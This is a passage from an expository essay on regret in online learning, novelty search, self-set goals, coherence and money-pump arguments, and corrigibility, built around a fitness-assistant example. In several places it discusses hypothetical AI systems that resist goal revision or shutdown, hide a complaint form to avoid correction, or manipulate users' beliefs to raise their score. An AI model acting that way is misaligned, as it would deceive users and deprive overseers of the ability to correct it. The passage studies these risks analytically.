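Here $\ell_t$ is the loss function in round $t$, $x_t$ is the learner's choice, and $u$ is a choice that stays the same in every round. A learner succeeds if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows. Orabona shows that a player who always guesses the average of the past numbers has a regret of at most $4+4\ln T$ after $T$ rounds, even if the adversary sees each guess before picking the number. After 1,000 rounds that is at most about 32, or 0.03 a round.

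Suppose a learner must choose between two options, A and B, whose losses alternate. It always takes the option with the lower total loss so far, breaking ties by choosing A in round 1 and B in round 3.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Loss of B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Learner's choice | A | A | B | A | |
| Learner's loss | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

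Always choosing A would have lost 2, and so would always choosing B, so the learner's loss of 3 gives a regret of 1. Choosing the better option in every round would have lost nothing, so the learner's *dynamic regret*, which is measured against that standard, is 3.

Choosing whatever would have done best so far worked in the guessing game because that choice moves only slightly when one more number arrives. Here it keeps switching between options. A learner that tossed a fair coin each round would lose 2 on average and have no regret. Practical algorithms hedge in a similar way, by gradually shifting probability towards the options that have done well.

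### Why a moving standard needs limits

Without further conditions, no learner can guarantee low dynamic regret, although it looks like the better standard for a changing world. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two options loses in each round. No learner can predict the coin, so over 10,000 rounds every learner loses about 5,000 on average. The better of the two fixed options loses about 4,960, because one of them will have been slightly luckier. Choosing the best option in each round would lose nothing. Regret is therefore about 0.004 a round and shrinks as the game goes on, while dynamic regret stays at 0.5 a round.

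*Adaptivity and Non-stationarity* (2021) explains that, in the worst case, dynamic regret cannot grow more slowly than the number of rounds $T$ unless something limits how the losses or the comparison choices vary. The usual limit is on the *path length* $P$, the total distance the comparison choice moves between rounds. The best possible guarantee is then of the order of $\sqrt{T(1+P)}$. If each switch between A and B counts as a distance of 1, $P$ is the number of switches, and the guarantee for 10,000 rounds is $100\sqrt{1+P}$, ignoring constants.

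| Switches in the best option | Order of the guarantee | Per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 99 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 9,999 | 10,000 | 1 |

The last row guarantees nothing, since a learner cannot lose more than 1 a round. A fitness assistant could keep up with a user whose best plan changes with the seasons, but no algorithm could keep up with one whose best plan changes at random every morning. An algorithm that does well against the best fixed choice will not necessarily do well against a changing one, and *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (2013) warns that it may do quite poorly.

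The sceptic's charge can be stated exactly. In the four-round example, switching between the options is one of 16 possible plans, ABAB, and the learner's dynamic regret of 3 is its ordinary regret against the best of those fixed plans. *An Equivalence Between Static and Dynamic Regret Minimization* (Jacobsen and Orabona, 2024) proves that dynamic regret can be written as ordinary regret in this way for all linear losses (those that are a weighted sum of the numbers making up the choice). It joins the $T$ choices into one long vector and treats that vector as a single fixed choice in a larger space.

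The larger space makes learning harder. With $N$ options to compare, standard methods keep regret over $T$ rounds to the order of $\sqrt{T\ln N}$. If each plan picks one of two options in every round, there are $2^T$ plans, and setting $N = 2^T$ turns that figure into about $0.83\,T$. The bound then grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so it doesn't guarantee that average regret per round falls. Jacobsen and Orabona also prove that it is impossible in general to guarantee that many small shifts in the benchmark would add very little regret.

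So a moving benchmark amounts to a fixed one, but this is a minor problem for the theory, which always relied on a standard. A more serious limit is that regret takes the losses as given. Suppose the assistant's loss each week comes from the developer's latest fitness formula. Low regret would then show that the assistant had coped with the changing formulas, but not that any revision was an improvement.

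### When the losses respond to the learner

Ordinary regret compares the learner's loss with what another choice would have lost in the rounds that actually occurred. This makes sense if the losses depend on something the learner can't affect, such as the weather, but not if they depend on the learner's earlier choices. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, point out that the comparison then describes an impossible situation, in which the adversary setting the losses reacts to the learner's real choices while the learner makes different ones. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) likewise finds no natural interpretation of ordinary regret against an adversary that adapts.

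A learner can even lower its regret by raising the losses of every action, which Arora and colleagues describe as learning "how to make its competitors look bad". Suppose one action always provokes the adversary into making every action lose 1 in the next round. A learner that repeats this action will lose almost every round, but all the alternatives will lose in those rounds too, so the learner's regret stays constant.

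In one proof by Arora and colleagues, the first move decides everything. In a fitness version, a brutal first session puts the user off so badly that they skip every session for the next 99 days, whatever the assistant suggests. The assistant loses 99 points, but its ordinary regret is zero because every other suggestion on those days would also have failed. Had it suggested gentle sessions from the first day, it would have lost nothing. *Policy regret* measures this difference. It is the learner's loss minus the loss it would have had if it had followed the other plan all along and the adversary had reacted to that plan. Ordinary regret also misses this kind of loss when a model is retrained in performative prediction. For the user whose sessions settled at about 13 minutes, the assistant has no ordinary regret, but its policy regret is about 11 points a day compared with 20 minutes.

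"Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary: from Regret to Policy Regret" proves that for every learner there is some adversary that makes policy regret grow in proportion to the number of rounds. The learner has to make a first move without knowing which first moves are irreversible. It can do better if the adversary remembers only a limited number of recent rounds. The learner can then hold each choice for a batch of rounds longer than that memory and treat the average loss over the batch as one observation. For an algorithm whose ordinary regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, this gives policy regret of the order of $T^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, that is a policy regret of 10,000 over a million rounds, compared with an ordinary regret of 1,000.

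This theorem helps a real assistant only if the user recovers from bad weeks. If the effects of a bad week fade within a month, the developer can try each plan for several months and compare them fairly, though only a few plans will fit into a year. The theorem does not help if a bad week permanently damages the user's knee.

### Selecting for what is new

In online learning, somebody still supplies a loss in every round. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley tried searching without a goal. They had worked with Picbreeder, a site where people evolved pictures by picking the ones that interested them. Quanta Magazine (2019) describes novelty as their proxy for interestingness.

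In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argue that an objective may reward the wrong intermediate steps even if it describes the end correctly. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when its wearer pulls. Anyone rewarded for moving their fingers apart will never escape, because they must first push them together. Lehman and Stanley call such necessary early steps *stepping stones*.

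Novelty search runs like ordinary artificial evolution, in which a program makes a population of candidates, selects some, varies them and repeats. The program keeps an archive of unusual past behaviours. It scores each candidate $x$ by its average distance from the $k$ most similar behaviours, $\mu_1$ to $\mu_k$, in the archive and the current population:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

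Candidates in sparse regions score highly and reproduce. For example, a simulated two-legged robot first earns credit for falling over in different ways. Once it has used up the simple ways to fall, it has to stay upright for a while to do anything new.

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated wheeled robots in a maze. One version selected robots for finishing close to the exit, another selected them for finishing far from where other robots had finished, and a third selected at random. They ran each version 40 times on two mazes, the harder of which had dead ends that led close to the exit.

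| Selection by | Medium maze solved | Hard maze solved |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Chance | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

On the medium maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average to find a solution, while selecting for closeness to the goal needed about 56,000. On the hard maze, selecting for closeness did no better than selecting at random. Novelty search also did better with two-legged robots, though by a smaller margin. Over 50 runs, it produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for robots selected for distance. Its best robot walked 13.7 metres, against 6.8 metres for the best robot selected for distance.

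The objection to novelty search is that someone has to choose the measure of what is new. Lehman and Stanley agree that the measure "must be fitted to the domain", and their maze experiments show that the choice can matter. They first defined a robot's behaviour as its final position. When they defined it instead as the final distance from the exit, so that robots in opposite corners could count as the same, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs. It worked about as well as before when the definition recorded 200 points along the robot's route, and a coarse four-by-four grid made it about three times slower but did not stop it from working. A definition does harm when it fails to distinguish the intermediate behaviours that lead to the goal, and a designer who does not know the route to the goal may not know which definitions have this flaw.

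Novelty is also a proxy, and optimising it can stop producing useful results. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, a robot could always do something new by wandering off in a slightly different direction outside. Novelty search then succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, but selection by closeness did no better, succeeding in 2. Even inside the maze, the program could go on forever finding new places for the robot to stop, which they admit a human observer would find underwhelming.

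Lehman and Stanley removed the goal from selection but kept it as the test of success. The program checked whether each robot had reached the exit to determine when to stop, and the table counts successes by the same check. Singh, Lewis and Barto similarly let the reward in their grid world depend on thirst but judged the agent only by hunger. Without the exit check, Lehman and Stanley's search would still produce variety, but there would be no reason to prefer one product to another.

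Lehman and Stanley caution against concluding that novelty search is better than searching with an objective. They suggest using it to find rough solutions, which an ordinary objective can then refine, or combining novelty with a minimum standard. An assistant that chose fitness advice only for its novelty would soon run out of sensible suggestions, so its developer would want to rule out dangerous ones before rewarding new ones. To set that minimum standard, the developer again has to decide what the user needs.

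### Agents that choose their own goals

People take up chess or swimming, get good at it, and move on, usually without needing a researcher to decide which behaviours count as different. In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) asks how an artificial agent could generate its own objectives the way people do.

Gershman starts from an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the reward is 1 when the agent reaches a goal state and 0 otherwise. Choosing the goal is an action in a second decision problem, whose state consists of the current goal and the agent's condition, such as what it has already learned. The function that scores goals in this second problem is called the *subjective function* because the same goal may score differently for two agents, or for one agent at different times. The agent alternates between picking a goal and learning to reach it, so the process is a bi-level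 optimisation.

Any function could fill this role, so Gershman proposes five criteria for a good one:

- It should lead the agent to cover a wide range of goals instead of cycling among a few.
- It should expand that range efficiently, by favouring goals that the agent can achieve now and moving on once it has achieved them.
- It should reuse calculations that the agent already makes when it learns to reach a goal.
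- The agent should not be able to game it by self-deception, for example by declaring every state infinitely rewarding.
- It should not depend heavily on awkward design choices, such as whether hunger counts as part of the agent's state.

Ordinary expected reward fails the first criterion, because an agent that maximised it would choose the nearest easy goal again and again. Gershman instead uses *expected prediction error*. At each step, a standard learning method compares what the agent received with what it had predicted:

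$$\delta_t=R_g(s_t)+\gamma\hat V_g(s_{t+1})-\hat V_g(s_t)$$

Here $\hat V_g(s)$ is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward it will collect from state $s$ when pursuing goal $g$. The subjective function adds up these errors over the future, discounting later ones. Each step adds an estimate for the next state, and the following step subtracts the same estimate, so everything cancels except the rewards and the first estimate. If the estimates stay frozen during the calculation, the sum is

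$$U_g(s)=V_g(s)-\hat V_g(s)$$

This is the true value of pursuing the goal minus the value the agent expects. Suppose a household robot has these candidates, with invented numbers:

| Goal | True value | Estimated value | Expected prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb the stairs, before learning | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Climb the stairs, after learning | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Fly to the roof | 0 | 0 | 0 |
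| Open a window that usually sticks | 3 | 5 | −2 |

The robot picks the stairs while it underestimates the value of climbing them, and loses interest once it has learned that value exactly. It is never drawn to impossible goals, and it avoids goals whose value it overestimates. Some earlier systems give reward for prediction errors of either sign, and Gershman notes that these may spend a lot of time in states that turn out badly.

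A robot that has mastered everything would then have no reason to do anything. Gershman therefore mixes the two quantities, scoring each goal at $V_g-(1-\alpha)\hat V_g$, where $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha=0.2$, the stairs score 6.8 before learning and 2 afterwards, while a mastered goal worth 20 scores 4, so the robot learns the stairs first and then returns to the more valuable goal.

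The fourth criterion is the hardest to satisfy. An agent that made every state rewarding would soon learn to predict the rewards, and its errors would fall to zero. It could instead keep its estimates low so that success always came as a surprise. Gershman answers that slower learning would reduce the value the agent obtains. This holds if the agent uses the same estimates to improve its behaviour. But if it could keep its estimate of the stairs at 4 while still climbing them perfectly, the goal would score 6 forever.

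Gershman supports the theory with findings about people. In one experiment, researchers put a box of stickers at the end of a spiral marked on the floor. Children told to fetch the stickers walked straight to the box, while most of those invited to play followed the spiral. The theory would explain this by saying that a harder, self-chosen goal offers more surprise, though other theories of curiosity would also explain the result. Gershman says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm, and leaves open how well it would work with a very large number of goals.

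Gershman himself makes the sceptic's argument that the two-level problem can be treated as one ordinary problem with a larger state, because anything inside the agent, such as hunger or knowledge, can count as part of the environment's state. The function that scores the goals then stays fixed even as the goals change. He sees two levels as useful because an agent with a settled goal has a much smaller problem to solve. The five criteria come from outside the agent, since they express what a researcher wants from a general intelligence, and none of them concerns whether the chosen goals are good for anyone else. A fitness assistant built on this principle might stop working on its user's sleep as soon as it could predict how the user sleeps.

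### Learning without a score to maximise

In *Learning Beyond Optimization*, the physicist Sheng Ran (2026) tries to avoid even an objective that the system sets for itself. Systems that learn by maximising information or minimising prediction error have no external target, but they still optimise a number, so in Ran's view they reformulate the objective without eliminating it. Ran adds that biologically inspired rules that appear to have no objective often turn out, under certain assumptions, to minimise a hidden one.

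The proposal separates the system's fast, moment-to-moment activity from the slower-changing connections that shape it. Ran argues that because no score shows whether a change helped, the connections should stay fixed until there is lasting evidence that something is wrong. The signs are that the activity has frozen, keeps to a small part of the available states, or has drifted somewhere it cannot return from. A small simulation tests the idea with simplified versions of the first two signs and omits the third.

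At each step the simulation combines them into a "badness" score $B$ between 0 and 1, which feeds a running quantity called stress:

$$Z_{t+1}=(1-\lambda)Z_t+\lambda B_t$$

With $\lambda=0.1$ and badness at its maximum, stress rises from zero to 0.19 after two steps and 0.52 after seven. If the threshold is 0.5, a short period of high badness leaves the connections fixed, while a long one starts a period in which they may change. Each reorganisation adds to badness.

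In the simulation, stress built up until it triggered a burst of change in the connections, then fell. The connections stayed almost constant between bursts. When Ran let them change all the time, they drifted without settling. This supports the claim that a threshold can divide change into distinct episodes, but it does not show that the system learned anything useful, because the system had no task.

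Ran's system responds to badness as a thermostat responds to temperature. It does not search for the connections that minimise badness, so calling badness its objective function would stretch the term. But Ran chose what counts as bad, where the thresholds lie and how heavily to penalise a change. The simulation also cuts a period of change short if stress has not fallen enough, so the same number determines which changes may continue. The designer still sets a standard, in the form of a range in which the system should stay.

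Most research on aligning AI systems with human values has assumed that developers must find the right aims before a system starts to act. *Alignment as a Dynamic Process*, a 2022 paper, argues that there is a substantial probability that the aims of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad human-like abilities, would change fundamentally during its lifetime. Developers' main task would then be to design a *meta-function*, a rule one level above the system's aims that guides those aims to an equilibrium at which its behaviour accords with human values.

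An equilibrium is not hard to reach. Retraining the fitness assistant on a user who did not initially like exercise led steadily to an equilibrium with sessions of zero minutes. The harder requirement is therefore that the behaviour accord with human values, and a developer could not check this by watching the aims settle. The developer would need some way to judge the aims as they change, including early aims that the system later abandons.

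## Whether an agent with changing objectives can be consistent

A developer who keeps revising the fitness formula ends up with a system that ranks the same two plans one way in March and the opposite way in June. Some AI safety researchers have argued that a very capable agent would come to act on a single consistent objective, because choosing inconsistently makes it lose things it cares about. If they are right, a feedback-driven target is at best a stage on the way to a fixed one.

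### The argument from exploitation

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley lays out the argument before attacking it. A strategy is *dominated* if some available alternative is better in one respect the agent cares about and no worse in any other.

1. Unless an agent chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of a utility function, it is liable to follow dominated strategies.
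2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not follow dominated strategies.
3. So they will choose as if they were maximising the expected value of a utility function.

This conclusion concerns how an agent's preferences fit together at one moment. Showing that the agent has one *fixed* objective requires a separate argument that its utility function stays the same from day to day.

The usual support for the first premise is the *money pump*. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, gives a version in which someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. This person starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and then pays a small sum to trade B for A. They end up with A again but less money, and the cycle can repeat.

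### A money pump across time

Preferences that are never circular can lead to the same loss if they change between trades. Suppose the user of the fitness assistant holds a gym pass and can swap it for a running-club pass, or swap back, for a fee of 1 point each time. On Monday the user values the club pass at 10 points and the gym pass at 5. By Tuesday the user's tastes have changed, and the values are reversed. Neither pass starts until Wednesday, so only the final holding and the fees matter.

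| Plan | Value by Monday's tastes | Value by Tuesday's tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the gym pass | 5 | 10 |
| Swap on Monday, keep the club pass | 9 | 4 |
| Swap on Monday, swap back on Tuesday | 3 | 8 |

Each swap looks like a gain of 4 points on the day the user makes it. After both swaps, the user has the original pass and 2 fewer points, which is worse than never swapping by either day's preferences. Monday's and Tuesday's preferences each satisfy all the axioms of expected utility, so satisfying them each day did not prevent the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes the general problem: some preferences lead a person to make a series of decisions that serves their own lasting concerns very badly.

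### Three ways of facing a change of taste

In the 1950s the economist Robert Strotz studied people who make plans they will later not want to follow. The economist Peter Hammond and the philosopher Edward McClennen later helped establish three types of chooser.

A *naive* chooser picks the plan that looks best today and assumes that they will carry it out. The naive user swaps for the club pass on Monday, expecting to keep it, and then swaps back on Tuesday, so the money pump works.

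A *sophisticated* chooser predicts their own later choices and reasons backwards from them. This user knows that if they bought a club pass on Monday, they would return it on Tuesday, so Monday's real options are worth 5 and 3. The user keeps the gym pass and pays nothing.

A *resolute* chooser adopts the plan that looks best on Monday and follows it on Tuesday because they adopted it. A user who chooses this way pays one fee and keeps the club pass, although on Tuesday they would prefer to swap back.

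The sophisticated and resolute users both escape the pump, but the sophisticated one can still waste points in another way. Suppose the club also sells a pass that nobody can exchange, for an extra 1.5 points. By Monday's tastes it is worth $10-2.5=7.5$, which beats keeping the gym pass, so the sophisticated user buys it. The resolute user gets the same membership without the extra charge and is 1.5 points better off by either day's tastes.

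Resolute choice also has a drawback, since on Tuesday the user must act against every preference they now have to satisfy tastes they have lost. Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice. The money-pump arguments depend on that chapter, because a resolute chooser could avoid many of the pumps by sticking to a plan.

The lock matters most for AI systems. An assistant that knows nothing about coming revisions is a naive chooser. It might buy the user an annual membership in week five and pay to cancel it in week six, but it has no motive to resist the revision. A sophisticated assistant sees the revision coming and, if its horizon is long enough, may give something up to prevent it, like the assistant in the earlier example that gained by hiding the complaint form.

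### Changes of belief

Someone can make exactly the same trades without any inconsistency. Suppose the user's goal never changes, but on Monday there is a 30% chance that a bad knee will make the running club worthless. The club pass is worth 10 if the knee is sound, and the gym pass is worth 5 either way. The club's offer closes on Monday night, and a doctor will examine the knee on Tuesday. Swapping on Monday and returning the pass if the news is bad is worth

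$$0.7\times 9+0.3\times 3=7.2$$

on average, against 5 for keeping the gym pass. If the knee does turn out to be bad, the user ends up with the original pass and two fees to pay, just like the user whose tastes changed. But this user followed the best plan available and was merely unlucky.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* uses everyday examples to distinguish updating a belief from being inconsistent. A smoker who thinks cigarettes are worth the money, but changes their mind on learning that cigarettes cause cancer, has only updated a belief. Someone who decides on Tuesday not to drink whisky before the weekend, even if extremely tempted, and then drinks it on Wednesday is inconsistent, because they had already allowed for the temptation and learned nothing new. A useful test is whether the earlier self would have made the later choice if they had known what the later self knows.

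By this test, many revisions of the fitness formula are harmless. A revision corrects a mistake if the developer would have written week six's formula in week one, had they known how worn out the user would feel by week six. In an assistance game, every revision corrects a mistake, because the person's payoff stays fixed and only the robot's beliefs about it change. The same is true under the single top-level objective that Silver and Sutton describe in a footnote.

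Designers can rarely tell from the data which kind of change has occurred. Carroll and colleagues point out that current methods for learning rewards from people mix preferences with beliefs, moods and passing states. To these methods, someone who declines breakfast because they have just eaten it looks like someone who has stopped liking breakfast. Modelling beliefs separately would help, but the designer would still face a moral choice. If the system scores well whenever the user is satisfied, it can raise its score by giving the user false beliefs. The designer could instead score each step by how the user would judge it if their beliefs were correct, but would then need some way to decide which beliefs are correct.

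### What the theorems prove

Thornley's main objection to the argument from exploitation is that no theorem states its first premise. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem only connects the four axioms with a utility function. Exploitation plays no part in it, or in Leonard Savage's theorem, which also derives an agent's probabilities from its preferences. *Dutch book* arguments do concern exploitation, since they show how a bookmaker can arrange a sure loss for someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability, but they put no limits on preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest because it connects undominated policies with expected utility, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

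Gustafsson gives a money pump for each of the four axioms, which would fill the gap. Thornley replies that these arguments rest on substantive assumptions about how an agent behaves in a series of trades. They are also about what rationality requires, whereas the argument about AI depends on a prediction of what advanced systems will do. Thornley focuses on completeness, the axiom that an agent can always rank two options or rate them equal, because Gustafsson's pumps for the other three axioms assume it.

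Ruth Chang's money pump for completeness applies to the user who was still torn between a marathon and Sunday lunches after being offered free running shoes. The user starts with the marathon plan and the shoes. Being torn, the user may switch to the lunches and then, still torn, to the marathon plan without the shoes, giving up the shoes for nothing in return.

The user's preferences allow each of these switches but don't require any of them. Thornley proposes blocking the money pump with a rule against choosing any option worse than one already turned down. A user who followed this rule after giving up the marathon with shoes would refuse the marathon without them and keep the lunches.

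Thornley also argues that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows which trades are coming, and plans backwards. Suppose it can take A now, or go on and choose between B and C. If B is worse than A, the rule requires an agent that goes on to choose C. This would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. But then C would also be worse than A, and the agent would have foreseen this and taken A at the start.

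Real agents seldom know every trade in advance. Thornley answers that a loss caused by ignorance does not show a defect in the agent's preferences. This defends the philosophical point, but a developer who bears such losses may still want a system that avoids them.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, also dispute the second premise. They note that perfect consistency takes computation, and draw on the philosopher Adam Bales, who argues that behaving as an expected utility maximiser can have considerable drawbacks and limited benefits. If checking every swap for consistency uses up 3 of the fitness user's points and the pump takes only 2, the user loses less by falling for the pump.

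Incomplete preferences look attractive for a system that people need to correct, because it could treat its present goal and a revised one as incomparable and resist neither. Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* works out a formal rule for keeping agents with such preferences safe from exploitation. A designer might want a system that has no preference about whether people press its shutdown button. But a commenter on that work reads the rule as making the system pick one of the incomparable plans when it starts, and from then on act as if it had complete preferences that agree with its choice. If the plan was to leave the button unpressed, the system would actively stop its operators from pressing it, and so resist correction even though it is safe from exploitation.

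### Any behaviour maximises something

Even if every advanced system maximised expected utility, that might reveal nothing about how it behaves. Rohin Shah, the first author of the goal misgeneralisation experiments described earlier, made this point with a construction that others had also used. Take any policy at all, let $h$ be the history so far and $a$ an action, and define

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the policy takes action } a \text{ after history } h\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

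The policy earns 1 at every step. No policy can earn more, so this one maximises $U$. The construction works for a robot that only twitches and for the user who paid to swap passes and swap back. (In tasks that can end early, $U$ must also give 0 for every step after a departure from the policy, or the agent could gain by departing from it to make the task last longer.)

Money-pump arguments lose their force when whole histories count as outcomes. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of a traveller who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not exploited the traveller, who wanted a few days in Paris. Requiring an agent to care only about where it ends up would restore that force, but it would also exclude sensible goals such as a preference for variety in training.

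In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo (2019) broadly agrees with Shah but thinks the issue is more complex than Shah suggested. In *Comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez accepts the construction but adds that a utility function explains behaviour only if it predicts that behaviour more briefly than a plain record would. "It wants to win" is a short description that predicts thousands of a chess program's moves. For a robot that twitches left or right at random, the utility function $U$ has to list each twitch, so it is no shorter than the record.

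Grace replies that coherence concerns what goes on inside an agent as well as its behaviour. Grace imagines an assistant that buys a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades it to $7 to add morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership whose only advantage over the $5 version is morning classes it can't attend. Some utility function over histories fits this sequence. But if the assistant actually contains separate preferences for better memberships and for saving money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it is wasting money by its own standards.

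If changing objectives make an agent inconsistent, both the agent and its makers have a reason to correct this, and the agent may lose out to more consistent ones. Grace expects these pressures to make systems more goal-directed on average, but admits that nobody knows how strong they are. They may be weak, since people are still inconsistent after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution.

Grace also describes a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. Its preferences are coherent because it treats a red ball on Tuesday as a different good from a red ball on another day, so it has no internal reason to change them. Its owner may still object. If the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the creature buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have spent $2 more than they needed to. An agent whose objective changes can therefore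 be consistent by its own standards and still be wasteful by the standards of the people it works for.

### Putting the changing part into the state

As with the Tuesday ball, a fixed reward function can represent a changing objective. If the state records the date, the user's current tastes, or the system's current goal, the same function can reward different things in different states. Gershman makes this point about agents that choose their own goals, and Carroll and colleagues prove a similar result for people whose judgement changes. Once a designer chooses how to score whole histories, there is an ordinary problem with one fixed reward that has exactly the same best policies. Their proof puts the entire history into the state and gives zero reward until the last step, when the system receives the history's score.

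Applied to the two passes, the construction needs only a single payment on Wednesday, based on what happened on both days. The designer still has to say how large it is. If Monday's tastes set it, the best plan is to swap and keep the club pass. If Tuesday's set it, the best plan is to keep the gym pass. If the designer gives Monday's tastes a weight $w$ and Tuesday's a weight $1-w$, the plans score as follows:

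| Plan | Score |
|---|---|
| Keep the gym pass | $10-5w$ |
| Swap on Monday, keep the club pass | $4+5w$ |
| Swap on Monday, swap back on Tuesday | $8-5w$ |
| Buy the club pass that nobody can exchange | $2.5+5w$ |

Keeping the gym pass is best when $w$ is below 0.6, and the ordinary club pass is best when it is above. The double swap always scores 2 points less than keeping the gym pass, and the locked pass always scores 1.5 points less than the ordinary club pass. Consistency therefore rules out these two wasteful plans whatever the weight, but it does not determine which of the other two to choose.

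Carroll and colleagues make the same criticism more generally. Including a person's judgement in the state does not settle which of their changing judgements should count, unless the designer assumes that the reward for each step should be the person's evaluation at that time. That assumption gives the real-time objective, under which the system turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. It ignores any objection the person has now to being manipulated later, even happily.

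### Why a goal should stay fixed

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist asked why so many discussions of advanced AI assume that an outermost loop holds a goal, which nothing inside the system can update, and directs all the system's reasoning towards it. People do not seem to work this way. A child of eight who loves spaceships may become an engineer and later a physicist, and neither the adult nor the child need regard this as a failure. People became far more capable than other apes without a fixed outer goal, and their abilities to plan and reason serve many different aims. The question matters to nostalgebraist because other agents could argue with a system about its goals if those goals can develop, but not if they are fixed.

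The common reply that agents preserve their goals explains why an agent that already has a fixed goal would keep it, but not how the agent came to have one. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill, because he would judge its effects by the values he has now. Similarly, a system that evaluates a revision of its goal by its present goal will nearly always judge the revision to be worse.

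Defenders of the assumption answer that an unstable agent is like several agents fighting over the same resources. In one example, a woman turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then wants very different things. Her human self will try to chain up the werewolf, or the two may agree on a compromise goal and stick to it. Each would prefer almost any settlement to an endless struggle. If the fitness user's tastes alternated every day and the user swapped passes every time, the user would lose 100 points in fees over 100 days, but at most 1 point under any settlement.

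This argument is strong for goals that keep reversing but weak for goals that develop. The child who becomes a physicist loses something only once with each change, because a trader can't sell back an ambition the child no longer wants. The pressure to settle on one goal depends on how often an agent undoes its earlier work and how much it loses each time.

Training may also select for consistency. If it scores later outcomes, behaviour that goes in circles will score poorly, so the odd preferences in Shah's construction would rarely survive. One contributor to the discussion *Contra strong coherence* notes that AlphaZero wins at go reliably without getting distracted, and thinks the open question is whether anyone will soon build a general system like it. But this kind of selection works within a training run. When Cursor replaces one reward function with another, the next round of training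 rewards Composer for doing well on the new function and does not penalise it for differing from the previous version. Developers can therefore get a system that pursues each objective single-mindedly but changes objective every few weeks.

It is also unclear whether greater intelligence alone makes an agent consistent. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* discusses the claim that more intelligent things tend to behave less coherently. One reader objects that this pattern may not carry over to AI, because the processes that produce AI are very different from those that produced people and animals.

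*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) studies how to build an agent that lets people change its goal. It treats the goal, which consists of the reward function and discount factor, as part of the state. The best policy for the present goal then depends on what the agent will do under later goals, so the policies for all the goals have to form an equilibrium, in which each is best given the others. This formalizes sophisticated choice, and the agent still has the sophisticated chooser's reason to accept a loss in order to lock in its present goal.

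The remedy uses an imagined version of the world in which the goal stays the same whenever an update arrives through a channel the developer has designated. In the complaint form example, the assistant gained by hiding the form because a revision would lower its score under its present formula. If accepting the revision gave the assistant the score it would have expected under an unchanged formula, it would lose nothing and have no reason to hide the form. The result does not cover an agent that values keeping its goal for its own sake, which would still resist the revision.

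An assistant that calculates this way has no reason to prepare for the next formula either. Like a naive chooser, it might buy the annual membership a week before a revision makes the membership useless. A developer may accept that waste to get an assistant that does not interfere with being corrected.

### What a revised target can keep

An objective that changes with feedback can be as consistent at any one time as a fixed one. Each version of the fitness formula ranks all plans without cycles, and the assistant can pursue that version coherently until the next one replaces it.

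The assistant can also avoid plans that are worse by every version of the formula. The developer can prevent a double swap without deciding whose tastes matter most, and simple precautions help a lot, such as buying monthly passes and including the cost of switching in each formula. Recurring reversals need a different fix. If the user wants hard sessions at the start of every week and rest at the end, the developer can put the day of the week into one formula and stop revising it.

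When feedback changes an objective, its versions no longer agree. The best plan under week twelve's formula is not the best under week six's, and the developer can calculate a score for the whole year only after deciding how much weight to give each version. The assistant must also give up defending its current formula against changes, which is an advantage for people who may need to correct it.

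None of these losses arises if every revision corrects a belief about a lasting goal, because the goal itself stays the same. If some revisions change the goal, the developer can check that the change in week twelve did not waste money or undo the change in week six, but passing both checks would not make the new formula better than the old one. Under each formula, the plan it recommends scores highest.

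## Whether "what works" can serve as the standard

A developer who cannot define fitness might still defend the week-twelve formula by saying it works better than the previous one. Sceptics answer that either the developer has a fixed objective and has not written it down, or nothing makes the new formula better than the old one.

### The regress argument

The sceptics' reasoning has four steps:

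1. To call a result effective is to compare it with a standard.
2. A standard that decides what a system should do is a target for that system.
3. Revising a standard improves it only if some further standard ranks the new version above the old.
4. So either every standard needs another behind it, without end, or the chain stops at one final objective that feedback never revises.

John Dewey (1859–1952) helped found pragmatism, a school of philosophy that judges ideas by their practical consequences. He held that people should test value judgements by acting on them and seeing whether they value the results. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, the standard objection is that this method assesses only the value of means, and that judging results requires an ultimate end from outside practice.

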